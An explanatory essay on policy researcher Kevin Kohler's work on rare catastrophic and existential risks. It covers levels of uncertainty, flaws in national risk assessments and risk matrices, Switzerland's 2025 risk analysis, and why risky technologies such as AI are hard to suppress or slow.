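# Kevin Kohler on global catastrophic and existential risk from AI and other technologies

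## Who Kevin Kohler is and how he describes rare, extreme risks

Kevin Kohler is a Swiss policy researcher who writes about disasters, new technology and how governments try to anticipate both. Much of his work concerns low-probability, high-impact risks, meaning events that are unlikely in any given year but would do extreme damage. Examples include pandemics, nuclear accidents, very large volcanic eruptions and a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these events would badly hurt one country and leave most of the world unaffected, while others could kill people on every continent. Governments have to decide how much to spend on each risk, usually with little or no experience of such an event.

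### Career and writings

From 2019 to 2022 Kohler was a researcher at the Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university. He worked there on disaster risk, cybersecurity policy and strategic foresight (the organised study of possible futures to inform decisions), according to *Kevin Kohler* by foraus, a Swiss foreign-policy think tank where he is a Policy Fellow for science and technology. In December 2022 he moved to the World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings and publishes the *Global Risks Report*. He worked in its Global Risks team until 2024 and managed its Global Future Council on Complex Risks, as he writes in the Roots of Progress Institute's *Kevin Kohler*.

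Kohler has worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance since 2024, according to the author's note in *Machinocene*, Reletter's directory entry for his newsletter. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes the institute as a Geneva think tank that now focuses on diplomacy about frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

Kohler's newsletter, Machinocene, is a personal publication, and he labels the views in it as his own. Its stated subject is how to prepare for "a future filled with AGIs", and in particular how public policy and international institutions should adapt. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.) The word "Machinocene" predates the newsletter and appears in the title of a 2016 Aeon essay, *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene*, about the prospect of intelligence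 in non-biological systems. In his profile for the Roots of Progress Institute, Kohler says he is interested in the "long-term transition to a machine-dominated economy and society".

The texts Kevin Kohler wrote alone are better evidence of what he thinks than those he wrote with others. ETH Zurich's page *Kevin Kohler* lists 26 publications, including both kinds. He alone wrote a 2020 report on Estonia's cyber policy and a 2022 report on whether the internet is breaking up into national pieces. He wrote *Measuring Individual Disaster Preparedness* (2020) with Andrin Hauri, Florian Roth and others. He, Hauri and Benjamin Scharte wrote a 2022 comparison of disaster warnings sent to mobile phones in Europe. The findings in these joint reports belong to all their authors. Kohler was also one contributor to the World Economic Forum's risk reports, but the Forum publishes them and the findings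 are its own.

Most of Kohler's vocabulary for rare, extreme risks appears in *Strategic Foresight* (Kohler, 2021), which reviews methods organisations can use to study the future. He wrote it at CSS for two Swiss federal clients, the Federal Office for Civil Protection and the commission that advises on nuclear, biological and chemical protection.

### Global catastrophic risk, existential risk and national disaster

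A global catastrophic risk is an event or process that could kill or seriously harm a large part of humanity across several continents. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and applies it to climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. An existential risk is a narrower term for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

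A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, some 800 million people, would be a global catastrophe. Its death toll would be about two hundred times the four million recorded COVID-19 deaths that Kohler cites as of 2021. It would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, because nine in ten people would survive, along with most of what they know and have built, and their descendants could recover, perhaps over generations. It would become existential if it set off a collapse from which humanity never recovered. An existential catastrophe also need not kill anyone at the outset. If people lived on but permanently lost all control over their future, humanity's potential would still be gone.

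A national disaster differs from both because the damage is limited enough that other countries can help. If an earthquake wrecked Basel, Switzerland would suffer terribly, but French and German rescue teams could arrive within hours, and the world's insurers, factories and hospitals would still be working. In a global catastrophe, the countries that would otherwise help are also in trouble. National risk assessments, in which governments regularly compare the hazards their countries face, can easily miss this difference because a government that counts only the damage inside its borders records only its own share of a worldwide disaster.

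Kohler opens the 2021 report with the term "low probability, high impact risks", which spans these categories and includes both the Basel earthquake and the pandemic. He can therefore ask governments to pay attention to such risks without making or relying on a claim about human extinction.

### Risk, uncertainty and who knows what

Chapter 3 of the report starts with the distinction the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921 between risk and uncertainty. As Kohler describes it, risk is what science can measure objectively, while uncertainty is what people assess by subjective estimates. An insurer with records of a million drivers faces risk, while a government wondering whether a neighbour will cut off its gas next winter faces uncertainty, because any probability it assigns will be somebody's judgement. Rare catastrophes can involve either. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, which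 brings the chance of an impact fairly close to a measured risk, but nobody has comparable data for a technology that does not exist yet.

Kohler uses the word "foresight" for work meant to reduce uncertainty about the future. Deciding what to do about the uncertainty that remains is part of risk management. For example, two ministers may agree that a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening this year and still disagree about whether to pay for protection.

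Kohler also thinks that some uncertainty will remain however much methods improve. Quantum physics may make the universe probabilistic at the smallest scale. Many larger systems are chaotic, which means that small initial differences grow into widely different outcomes, so knowing the present approximately is not enough to predict the future even approximately. Societies are also extremely complex, in a sense that he takes from computer science. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that simulates it well enough in the respects one cares about. A star has more atoms than all of humanity, yet a simple program can approximate its gravity. A long conversation between two particular people is much harder to simulate, and a world of billions of people and their machines is harder still by many orders of magnitude.

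Another obstacle is that people react to forecasts. Kohler gives the example of a 2003 Goldman Sachs forecast that the economies of Brazil, Russia, India and China would outgrow those of six rich countries by 2040. The forecast helped bring about the BRICS group of states, whose members otherwise had little in common. Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, which is desirable when they predict disasters. But if a government heeds a warning and the disaster never comes, it is hard to tell whether the warning was right. This makes it difficult to judge forecasters of rare events by their record.

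For practical use Kohler recommends a grid of knowns and unknowns. Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, made the idea famous in 2002 when he spoke about missing evidence of weapons in Iraq, though versions of it go back at least to a fourteenth-century Persian poet. The first word in each pair refers to awareness of an issue, the second to the degree of knowledge about it:

- Known knowns are matters whose causes an organisation understands and can manage as facts.
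- Known unknowns are events about whose probability and impact it has some knowledge, but not enough.
- Unknown knowns are things that somebody in the wider community knows and the organisation's decision-makers do not.
- Unknown unknowns are possible events that nobody anticipates, inside the organisation or outside it.

Kohler chose his definition of unknown knowns from several readings. Other writers use the phrase for repressed knowledge, or for wisdom in traditions whose followers cannot explain why they work. He prefers his version because it suggests a remedy. If the knowledge already exists somewhere, the organisation has to collect it, for instance through better links with outside experts. Unknown unknowns require the imagination to think of events that are on nobody's list. A ministry confuses the two tasks if it brainstorms about unheard-of threats while neglecting the published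 research on familiar ones.

Swiss pandemic planning before COVID-19 comes close to an unknown known. According to ETH Zurich's summary of a 2020 chapter by Hauri, Kohler, Scharte and Andreas Wenger, experts had known about many of the weaknesses, but the authorities addressed them only hesitantly because they lacked pressure and political attention. The case also exposes a weakness in Kohler's grid, which sorts problems by who knows about them and so doesn't account for a government that knows about a problem but doesn't act on it.

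Kohler advises using animal names for risks in moderation, since they often duplicate one another and a plain description needs less explaining. The writer Nassim Taleb's "black swan" stands for an unknown unknown, and after the 2008 financial crisis others added gray rhinos, black elephants, dragon-kings and a black jellyfish.

### Five levels of uncertainty

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, and at Delft University of Technology found Knight's two-part distinction too coarse. They replaced it with a scale that runs from near certainty to ignorance and has no separate category for risk. Kohler adopts the scale and briefly explains how an analyst can move down it.

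| Level | What an analyst can state | How to get to the level below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future, whose sensitivity to small changes the analyst can test | – |
| 2 | One forecast with a margin of error, or several scenarios with a probability for each | Settle on a single future and test how robust it is |
| 3 | Several scenarios, ranked from more to less likely | Assign probabilities |
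| 4 | Several plausible scenarios that nobody can rank | Rank them |
| 5 | An unknown future, including events that nobody anticipates | Define scenarios |

Level 4 can arise because data are missing, researchers do not understand how the system works, or experts disagree about what is likely. Kohler calls Level 5 deep uncertainty, meaning that analysts cannot confidently state either the possible outcomes or their probabilities. He describes it as recognised ignorance, which presumably means that analysts know their list of scenarios is incomplete but do not know what is missing.

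The right-hand column needs some caution because anyone can easily rank scenarios or attach percentages to them. Doing so reduces the uncertainty only if evidence or a tested method supports the numbers. Without that support, the problem is still at level 4, even if it is presented as level 2.

Three hazards show how the scale works. The placing is an illustration and not Kohler's own.

A power shortage sits around level 2. Engineers can use long records of demand, weather and plant failures to calculate how likely a shortfall is in a given winter. If the shortage would result from a political decision, such as a neighbouring country's ban on electricity exports, these records help less and level 3 fits better.

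The level for a large volcanic eruption depends on the question. Kohler notes that governments usually estimate naturally recurring hazards, such as earthquakes, from long-term historical data. Eruptions also leave deposits that geologists can date and count, so how often a very large eruption happens somewhere on Earth is a level 2 question, though the estimate has a wide margin of error. The effect of such an eruption on harvests, trade and public order today is closer to level 3 or even 4, because no modern economy has been through one of the largest eruptions.

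A catastrophe caused by AI belongs mostly at level 4. Researchers can describe several routes to it, including deliberate misuse, an accident in a military system and a loss of human control, but they disagree widely about how likely each one is, and such disagreement is part of what defines level 4. Many experts publish probabilities, which could suggest level 2, but these are subjective estimates in Knight's sense and they differ greatly. Part of the risk may also belong at level 5, since there may be routes that nobody has described.

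A high level on this scale means that nobody can state the probability with much confidence, and the true figure could be high or low. A government that leaves a hazard out of its planning because experts cannot agree on its probability is in effect treating that probability as zero.

People disagree about how to value outcomes as well as how probable they are. The full version of the scale that Kohler reproduces has a line for the weights people put on outcomes, and these also become less certain from level to level. He reports a related idea from the policy scholar Andy Stirling, who uses "ambiguity" to mean disagreement about how to frame or value outcomes. Such disagreement is common with existential risk. How much worse extinction would be than the death of a tenth of humanity depends on what one thinks about people who have not been born, and better forecasting will not settle that.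 Kohler concludes that scientists should be involved when risks are complex or uncertain, that the people affected should also be involved when risks are uncertain, and that civil society can contribute mainly on questions of values.

### Why prepare for what may never happen

Kohler wrote the report in the second year of the COVID-19 pandemic and opens with it. Besides the deaths, the pandemic had cut global output by trillions of dollars and changed how people travelled, worked and met. He concludes that such risks deserve monitoring and action, and that the pandemic has made people readier to "think about the unthinkable", a phrase from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn that the chief of the Swiss Armed Forces had taken up. COVID-19 is good evidence that a rare disaster can happen and can cost far more than preparation would have, but it is weaker evidence for the value of foresight,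 because experts already knew so much about pandemics.

Kohler also argues more generally, without relying on the pandemic, that governments make decisions that shape the future whether or not they try to foresee it. In 1843 the US Congress voted on money for Samuel Morse's first telegraph line, and some members abstained because they did not understand the technology. The 89 who voted in favour probably did not foresee modern telecommunications either, but they still had to decide whether to fund the line.

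Kohler also gives the Collingridge dilemma as a reason to examine technologies early. While a technology is young, people can steer it but cannot easily tell what it will do. By the time its effects are plain, so much money, training and infrastructure depends on it that changing course is hard. He adds that foresight can get measurably better in some fields. Weather forecasts have improved, and so, to a more limited degree, have general political forecasts by the people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls superforecasters. Kohler concedes that success is difficult to assess for scenario planning and many other qualitative methods. Work on the rarest risks relies heavily on these methods and least on the kinds of forecasting with the best evidence of success.

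Kohler takes the case against prediction seriously. He cites twentieth-century planners who were sure of their vision and caused misery by pursuing it, from forced resettlement in the Soviet Union and Tanzania to Mao's campaign against sparrows. One might conclude that governments should stop guessing and build resilience, the capacity to withstand a shock, keep essential functions going and recover, whatever the cause. For example, a backup generator can keep a hospital running regardless of why the power failed.

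Kohler argues that foresight and resilience do not conflict. Governments can't afford to reinforce everything, so foresight helps them decide where resilience is worth paying for, and what people learn from actual disasters improves their foresight. His suggestion elsewhere in the report to keep mRNA vaccine production capacity running at all times fits this argument. That capacity would help against many different pathogens, and one state or group of states could provide it without a worldwide agreement. They wouldn't need to predict the next virus, but they would have to judge that new pandemics are likely enough to justify the cost.

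This seems right for most disasters, although money spent on forecasting units cannot be spent on generators, and Kohler does not say how to divide a budget between them. With existential risks, foresight can still help people choose which defences to build, but they cannot learn from an extinction afterwards. They would have to learn from near misses and smaller disasters of a similar kind.

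## How governments estimate rare disasters, and where the estimates fail

National risk assessments require officials to give numerical estimates even for disasters with few precedents, or none in their own country, such as a reactor accident or a very large volcanic eruption. Kohler compared several governments' estimates for the same rare disasters and found that some differed by a factor of thousands.

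Kohler wrote *National risk assessments of cross-border risks* alone. The Center for Security Studies published it in February 2023, about two months after he had left the center.

### Nine countries, five shared hazards

Kohler compared assessments by nine European countries and estimates by the reinsurer Swiss Re (a company that insures insurers) for an electricity shortage, a nuclear accident, a pandemic, a volcanic eruption and severe space weather, meaning a solar storm strong enough to disturb power grids and satellites.

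Each of these hazards can hit several countries at once, so comparing national estimates is informative. A solar storm reaches the whole continent, and fallout from a reactor crosses borders. Kohler calls the countries' risk profiles for these hazards correlated, so geography can explain only part of any enormous difference between their estimates. If Switzerland and the Netherlands disagree about avalanches, by contrast, both are probably right, because their terrain differs.

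In his abstract for the Center for Security Studies' *CSS Risk and Resilience Reports*, Kohler writes that governments' estimates of likelihood differ by up to 10,000 times for a severe nuclear accident and up to 5,000 times for a large eruption. Suppose, for illustration, that one government puts the yearly chance of a nuclear accident at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. The chance of at least one accident in 50 years, which is 1 − (1 − p)^50 for a yearly chance p, is then about 4.9% by the first estimate and 0.0005% by the second. If the accident would cost 100 billion francs, the first government could justify spending up to 100 million francs a year to eliminate the risk, and the second only 10,000 francs.

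These are the widest gaps between the countries' estimates, and a single outlier could produce them. Officials in different countries may also have had accidents of different sizes in mind. So the figures show how misleading a single national estimate can be, but not how much two typical countries differ.

### Where the gaps come from

Kohler attributes some of the differences to the choice of method. For nuclear accidents, officials can rely on safety models or on historical frequency. In a probabilistic safety assessment, engineers list the ways pumps, valves, power supplies and operators can fail, estimate the chance of each failure, and combine these into the chance of a release. The result can be extremely small. If each of three backup pumps fails once in a hundred times, the chance that all three fail together is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. They are not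 independent if a flood can disable all three pumps at once, and the true chance is then higher.

The historical method counts accidents instead. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two radioactive releases on the largest scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. That gives about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 2,500 a year for a country with four reactors. But two events are very few to base an estimate on, and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that western European countries never used. The historical figure is probably too high for a modern, well-run plant, but the model leaves out any causes of accidents its builders didn't think of.

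Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a reason to distrust the very low figures in particular. A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound, so the true estimate has to include the chance that it is not:

P(accident) = P(accident | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(accident | model flawed) × P(model flawed)

Suppose a model puts the risk at 1 in 10 million a year, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is seriously flawed and the real figure is 1 in 1,000 (again, invented numbers). The total risk is then about 1 in 100,000 a year, a hundred times the model's answer, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues tested this idea on risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Their argument means that a government quoting 1 in 10 million has to be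 extraordinarily sure of its model, though the argument doesn't show that the historical frequency is right.

The choice of dataset also affects the estimates. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers who published their own criticism of national risk assessments a month after Kohler's, report that Switzerland put the chance of an eruption affecting it at 1 in 70,000, while the United Kingdom gave a range from 1 in 20 to 1 in 4. Kohler cites a baseline of 1 in 3,000 a year for a European eruption of at least size 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, a scale on which each step means roughly ten times as much erupted material. The British range would suit a modest ash cloud that disrupts flights, so the two governments were probably counting different kinds of eruption.

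Estimates can vary widely even within one country. Switzerland's 2015 assessment put the yearly chance of a very strong solar storm, one that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field by about 1,600 nanotesla, at 1 in 80. The 2020 edition put it at 1 in 1,700, which lowers the chance over 50 years from about 47% to 3%. Officials changed the figure because of a mathematical analysis of how the intensity of storms changes with the time since the last one. According to Boyd and Wilson, later evidence from radiocarbon in tree rings may mean that large storms are much more common than scientists had thought, so the next revision could raise the estimate.

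Some governments estimate the severity of a future pandemic by starting from historical outbreaks and adjusting downward for modern medicine. Suppose a past pandemic killed 1% of the population, and officials assume that today's drugs and hospitals would prevent 90% of those deaths. In a country of nine million people, the planning figure falls from 90,000 deaths to 9,000. The adjustment is reasonable in principle, since doctors can treat much that they couldn't a century ago, but it assumes that patients can get treatment, and hospitals fill up in a severe pandemic. COVID-19 killed fewer than 0.6% of the people it infected, yet Kohler notes that it exceeded the worst pandemic scenario in most of the national assessments.

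### Distortions of the risk matrix

Most governments present their estimates in a risk matrix, a grid that places each hazard in a likelihood class and an impact class. Kohler criticises the five-by-five version, which appears in the international standard ISO 31010 and in EU recommendations, because it can lead readers to underestimate risks with extreme impacts.

The following example uses invented hazards and figures. Each likelihood class covers a tenfold range of annual probability, with class 3 covering 0.1% to 1% and class 4 covering 1% to 10%. Impact class 4 means 100 to 999 deaths, and class 5, the highest, means 1,000 or more. Each hazard's score is its likelihood class multiplied by its impact class, which is a common way of ranking hazards.

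| Invented hazard | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Likelihood × impact class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam failure | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Heat wave | 9% | 900 | 81 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Chemical fire | 1% | 100 | 1 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Severe pandemic | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 × 5 = 15 |

The pandemic ranks last, although its expected death toll is a hundred times that of the dam failure and a thousand times that of the fire. The top impact class has no upper limit, so a million deaths are rated the same as a thousand, while the pandemic's lower likelihood still moves it down a row. The heat wave and the fire share a cell despite an 81-fold difference. The grid also understates disagreement between estimates. A nuclear accident estimated at 1 in 1,000 a year would be in class 3 and one estimated at 1 in 10 million in class 1, so estimates that differ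 10,000-fold would be only two rows apart.

Such complaints predate Kohler's report. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) traces them to work by Anthony Cox and colleagues more than a decade earlier. An ordinal scale ranks classes but doesn't measure the distances between them. Class 4 is worse than class 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying class numbers has no clear meaning. The paper argues for fully quantitative assessment, with real units and probability distributions that carry the uncertainty through to the result.

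A matrix keeps likelihood and damage separate, whereas a single expected-loss figure cannot distinguish a frequent nuisance from a rare catastrophe. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from other industries, strongly recommends matrices because they are easy to use and let a company compare very different kinds of risk, but it also lists defects. A hazard's position depends on how finely one describes it. An official who splits "pandemic" into ten diseases gets ten less likely hazards, each of which may drop a row. Also, two risks in the lowest priority class do not add up to one in the class above.

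Officials can remove much of the distortion without abandoning the grid. They can add impact classes at the top until the worst scenario fits inside one, or plot actual values on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the quantity by ten. They can also show a range instead of a dot. These changes will not settle whether the probability of a reactor accident is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million, but a range would at least show readers that experts disagree.

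Kohler refers to European Commission guidance on which hazards countries should assess. The Commission recommends including any risk, however rare, whose likely impact exceeds 0.6% of gross national income, and ideally looking at least 25 to 35 years ahead. For a country with a gross national income of 800 billion francs, the threshold would be about 5 billion francs.

### Boyd and Wilson's wider criticism

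In *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, Boyd and Wilson object that governments leave assumptions unexplained and omit nearly all the largest risks. They reached this position independently of Kohler, and use his figures to support it in a summary of their paper.

To test the assumptions, they invented six risks, A to F, with different probabilities and death tolls, and ranked them repeatedly. They varied the scenario (a challenging case or the worst case), the time horizon (one year or 50), the discount rate on future harm (0% or 3%) and the decision rule. The ranking changed in seven of eight analyses. At a 3% discount rate, a death 50 years from now counts for about 23% of a death today. The horizon matters because many governments leave out hazards below some probability. If the cut-off is 1%, a hazard with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is left out of a one-year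 assessment but included in a 50-year one, where its chance is 4.9%.

They repeat Kohler's point about the matrix with their own example, in which risks B and D both land in the high-priority corner even though D's expected deaths are 20 times B's. They would drop the matrix rather than add classes to it, and rank risks by expected harm after agreeing in public on the scenarios, the time frame and the discount rate. They also propose an interactive online tool that would let experts and citizens question the assumptions, since few people outside government know them.

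Boyd and Wilson find few global catastrophic or existential risks, if any, in the five national assessments they studied and the nine that Kohler studied. Norway's assessment contains one sentence about an eruption that could cool the Earth by several degrees, but does not discuss what that would do to the world. Boyd and Wilson call leaving such risks out a "critical process error". They calculate that several existential risks each have a higher expected death toll than the hazards governments normally include, even over a single year and counting only people alive today. Their argument therefore does not require concern for future generations, and they suspect that appealing to such concern may make governments less willing to listen.

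The probabilities are the least reliable part of these estimates. An event that would kill everyone in a country of nine million has an expected toll of 900 deaths a year if its annual probability is 1 in 10,000, which would put it near the top of most lists. If the probability is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is less than one death a year, and the event would rank below lightning. Nobody can exclude either figure for most existential risks, so a ranking by expected deaths would depend mainly on whose guess officials adopted. Boyd and Wilson admit that the numbers are highly uncertain, but reply that the same is true of hazards already on the lists, such as the Swiss solar storm. This is a good argument against excluding existential risks, but a weaker defence of ranking them by a single number. Boyd and Wilson themselves want inclusion and debate to come before any ranking.

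### Switzerland's analysis of 2025

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, one of the federal clients for Kohler's 2021 foresight report, published the fourth edition of the country's national risk analysis, "Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland 2025", in early 2026. According to the office's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), 265 experts contributed, with six to 25 in each workshop. The office outlines a significant, a major and an extreme scenario for every hazard, but the experts estimate only the major one.

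The experts use the Delphi method, in which each writes down an estimate alone and the group then sees the spread. Those with the lowest and highest values explain their reasoning, and everyone may revise before the group settles on a figure. The experts estimate twelve kinds of damage, from deaths to loss of confidence in government, and the office converts them all into francs, counting each death as 7.4 million. For attacks and other malicious acts, it considers likelihoods unreliable, so experts rate plausibility from 1 to 5 instead and the office plots the results in a separate diagram.

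Pandemics and electricity shortages are by far Switzerland's greatest risks by expected yearly loss, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *What risks is Switzerland exposed to?* (2026). The rest of the top ten are earthquakes, large arrivals of people seeking protection, floods, windstorms, drought, power outages, heat waves and rockfalls. The office's *National risk analysis* (2026) also ranks risks by damage alone, which puts armed conflicts at the top alongside pandemics and earthquakes.

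The Swiss diagram avoids several of the faults Kohler describes. It has eight classes each for likelihood and damage, and it plots values in francs and years on logarithmic axes. But its highest class for deaths covers every toll above 10,000, and when experts choose that class instead of naming a number, the office enters 17,000. The pandemic scenario assumes that a quarter of the population, some 2.25 million people, is infected. If 0.6% of them died, the toll would be 13,500, and a disease ten times as deadly would fall in the same class. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top classes roughly on the scale of COVID-19, so most countries do worse. Boyd and Wilson found the Swiss method's upper classes seriously inadequate when they tried it in a workshop on nuclear war and its effects on a country outside the fighting.

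The office also uses different sources to estimate the likelihood of different hazards. It uses models for earthquakes and heat waves, published research for solar storms, and an expert committee for nuclear accidents, while for some hazards it relies entirely on the workshop. Kohler saw that such choices can lead countries to very different estimates, and here one diagram combines the results of different methods.

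The Swiss office acknowledges uncertainty in its text, warning that the diagrams "model risks, not reality" and that estimates for little-known hazards depend more on assumptions. But it shows each hazard as one point and keeps the experts' individual estimates internal, so readers cannot tell whether a figure reflects agreement or an average of widely differing estimates. Taarup (2025) raises a similar issue about Denmark's national risk profile, for which 15 agencies gave opinions on 14 threats, and calls for more debate about the strength of the knowledge behind such rankings. The Swiss office added workshops to compare hazards with one another, but participants could move an estimate by only one class, while the solar storm's fall from 1 in 80 to 1 in 1,700 crossed three classes.

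None of the 44 scenarios concerns AI. The nearest is a months-long cyberattack on government and business, which experts rated "somewhat plausible". Swiss civil protection planners have considered AI mainly as a trend. In a 2020 trend analysis, Kohler, Andrin Hauri, Florian Roth and others named it among the major developments of the decade. The 2024 edition, by Kamberaj, Aebi and colleagues, contributed to the new hazard catalogue. The selection rules would allow an AI scenario, since they admit hazards that could cause a disaster but have not yet done so.

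Some hazards on the list could become global catastrophes, but the scenarios describe much smaller events. The meteorite explodes over one region, and the volcano abroad disrupts European air traffic for several days, much as an Icelandic eruption did in 2010. An eruption on the scale of Tambora in 1815 could devastate harvests far away. Boyd and Wilson cite a yearly chance of 1 in 625 for one somewhere in the world, or about 7.7% over 50 years. That would fall in the fifth of eight likelihood classes in the Swiss scheme, well above the rarest.

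The office deliberately leaves out the most extreme scenarios, arguing that their very high damage would strongly influence priorities "without offering any concrete benefits for contingency planning". This is a fair point for a cantonal emergency team, because a plan for 12 weeks of rationed electricity is more useful to it than a plan for the collapse of world trade. It is less convincing for the federal government, which also decides about food reserves, research and diplomacy, and can't weigh a risk that its own analysis omits.

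In the United States, by contrast, RAND (2024) assessed global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years from AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, under a 2022 law that Boyd and Wilson praise. Switzerland could take a smaller step. It already outlines an extreme scenario for every hazard, and experts could estimate those too and show them in a separate diagram, without changing the operational ranking. The office would first have to write a scenario for AI.

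## AI beside other technological and natural catastrophes

People who write disaster scenarios for AI have to decide how much of the danger governments could avert by holding the technology back, a question that doesn't arise for volcanoes. In chapter 2 of his 2021 foresight report, Kohler argues that it is difficult to suppress a useful but risky technology worldwide and for a long time. His argument is about technology in general, and the chapter mentions AI mainly as one item in a long list of suggested general-purpose technologies, alongside writing, the steam engine and electricity. Such technologies have uses across the whole economy and prompt many further innovations.

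### Why useful but dangerous technologies spread

The argument rests partly on the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology is easiest to steer while people know least about its effects. David Collingridge advised running small experiments before investment and training make a technology too hard to change. That works when a small version of the technology behaves like the large one. It would help less if AI systems became dangerous only above a certain level of ability, because tests on weaker systems would then give reassuring results.

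Competition makes technology even harder to steer. Kohler follows the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that technology allows new ways of organising people and machines, some of which give an advantage over rivals. If economic or military competition is intense enough and lasts long enough, those that win will spread, even if nobody planned it. Kohler accepts that people build the machines, so societies can choose in the short run. Such choices are hard to maintain in the long run, because no world government can enforce them on every state, and a state that abstains has to worry about others that don't.

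This assumes that the technology helps whoever adopts it, as a better fighter jet does. An AI system that its builders could not control might not help them, and a government convinced of this would have a selfish reason to abstain. But it would have to be convinced before the system existed, and the Collingridge dilemma suggests that the evidence comes late. Whether two governments race may therefore depend as much on whether each expects to benefit from the system or lose control of it as on how much they distrust each other.

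Citing work by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, Kohler writes that the more actors are able to develop or deploy a technology, the more likely it is that at least one will. If each of n actors independently has a probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 5%, that is about 23% for five actors, 64% for twenty and 99% for a hundred. This doesn't require any of them to be reckless, since even if they all judge the danger honestly, the one who underestimates it most is the most likely to act. The formula doesn't account for how actors respond to one another. For example, one company's launch may push its rivals to follow, while an accident may put them off.

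Cheap components add to the number of actors. Gyroscopic sensors, which drones need to measure rotation, cost about $10,000 each in the 1990s, and smartphone research brought the price below $1. Kohler therefore advises foresight teams to study new uses of recently commercialised technology as well as the newest inventions, particularly when they are concerned with hostile non-state groups, which often lack money and deep expertise. By the same reasoning, a team worried about the misuse of AI should watch last year's freely downloadable models as well as the most advanced ones.

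Kohler concludes that high-risk technology with economic or military benefits is difficult to suppress "on a global scale and over prolonged periods of time". Even a small yearly risk of failure accumulates. If a worldwide ban has a 95% chance of surviving each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting two years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If the yearly figure were 99%, the chance of lasting fifty years would be about 61%.

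Restricting dangerous technologies is difficult, but states have at least partly succeeded before. Under the Montreal Protocol, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, helped by manufacturers who had found substitutes. Nuclear non-proliferation has also had some success, with only nine states having nuclear weapons more than eighty years after the first test, partly because weapons-grade material is hard to make in secret. AI resembles the nuclear case in that training the most advanced systems takes large data centres full of specialised chips, but anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it at almost no cost.

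### Proposals to slow AI down

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose that states halt dangerous advances in AI until development can continue without catastrophic risks, including human extinction. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The agreement would require restraint by every capable state for as long as the safety problem remains unsolved, which Kohler thinks is the hardest thing to get.

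More than 1,100 employees of AI companies made a more modest request in the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

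A three-month delay is far from lasting worldwide suppression, so Amodei's plan could succeed without proving Kohler wrong. The plan also fits the Collingridge dilemma, since a delay gives people time to learn about a system while they can still change course. The proposals do count against a crude version of the competition premise, in which no competitor ever asks for a slowdown. A company that would not slow down alone may want a rule that also binds its rivals, because caution would then no longer put it at a disadvantage.

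However, American law would not bind developers in China, and delaying the leading developers gives others time to catch up, which increases the number of capable actors. A proposal also shows only that some people want restraint, so a rule in force would be better evidence. If several governments restrained their leading developers for a decade while the commercial and military rewards kept growing, Kohler's conclusion would look too pessimistic.

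### Hazards without developers

Most of this reasoning doesn't apply to natural hazards. Competition doesn't cause volcanic eruptions and no treaty can make them rarer, so governments can only reduce the damage. The point about inertia does apply, because people invest in places exposed to hazards. Naples grew beside Vesuvius, and moving its homes, roads and businesses now would be enormously expensive, even though geologists understand the danger far better than the city's founders did.

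Pandemics fall between natural and technological catastrophes. A virus that jumps from an animal to a market trader has no developer, although people decide how the market operates. For the developers of an engineered virus, competition and the number of capable actors matter much as they do for AI. Kohler uses biological threats to show that some countermeasures need more cooperation than others. Unlike the standby vaccine production he recommends, closing wet markets worldwide to prevent animal viruses from infecting people, or tightening laboratory safety checks, depends on many countries and can fail if one of them does too little.

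These differences limit how useful it is for a government to compare probabilities. Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate of 1 in 625 a year for an eruption on Tambora's scale. That probability does not depend on what governments do, and it should be about the same in 2036. The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on how developers and governments behave, so an estimate means little without a stated assumption about policy. One expert could consistently estimate 5% if nobody regulates the technology and 0.5% under strict testing, but a single dot on a risk matrix would not show which policy was assumed.

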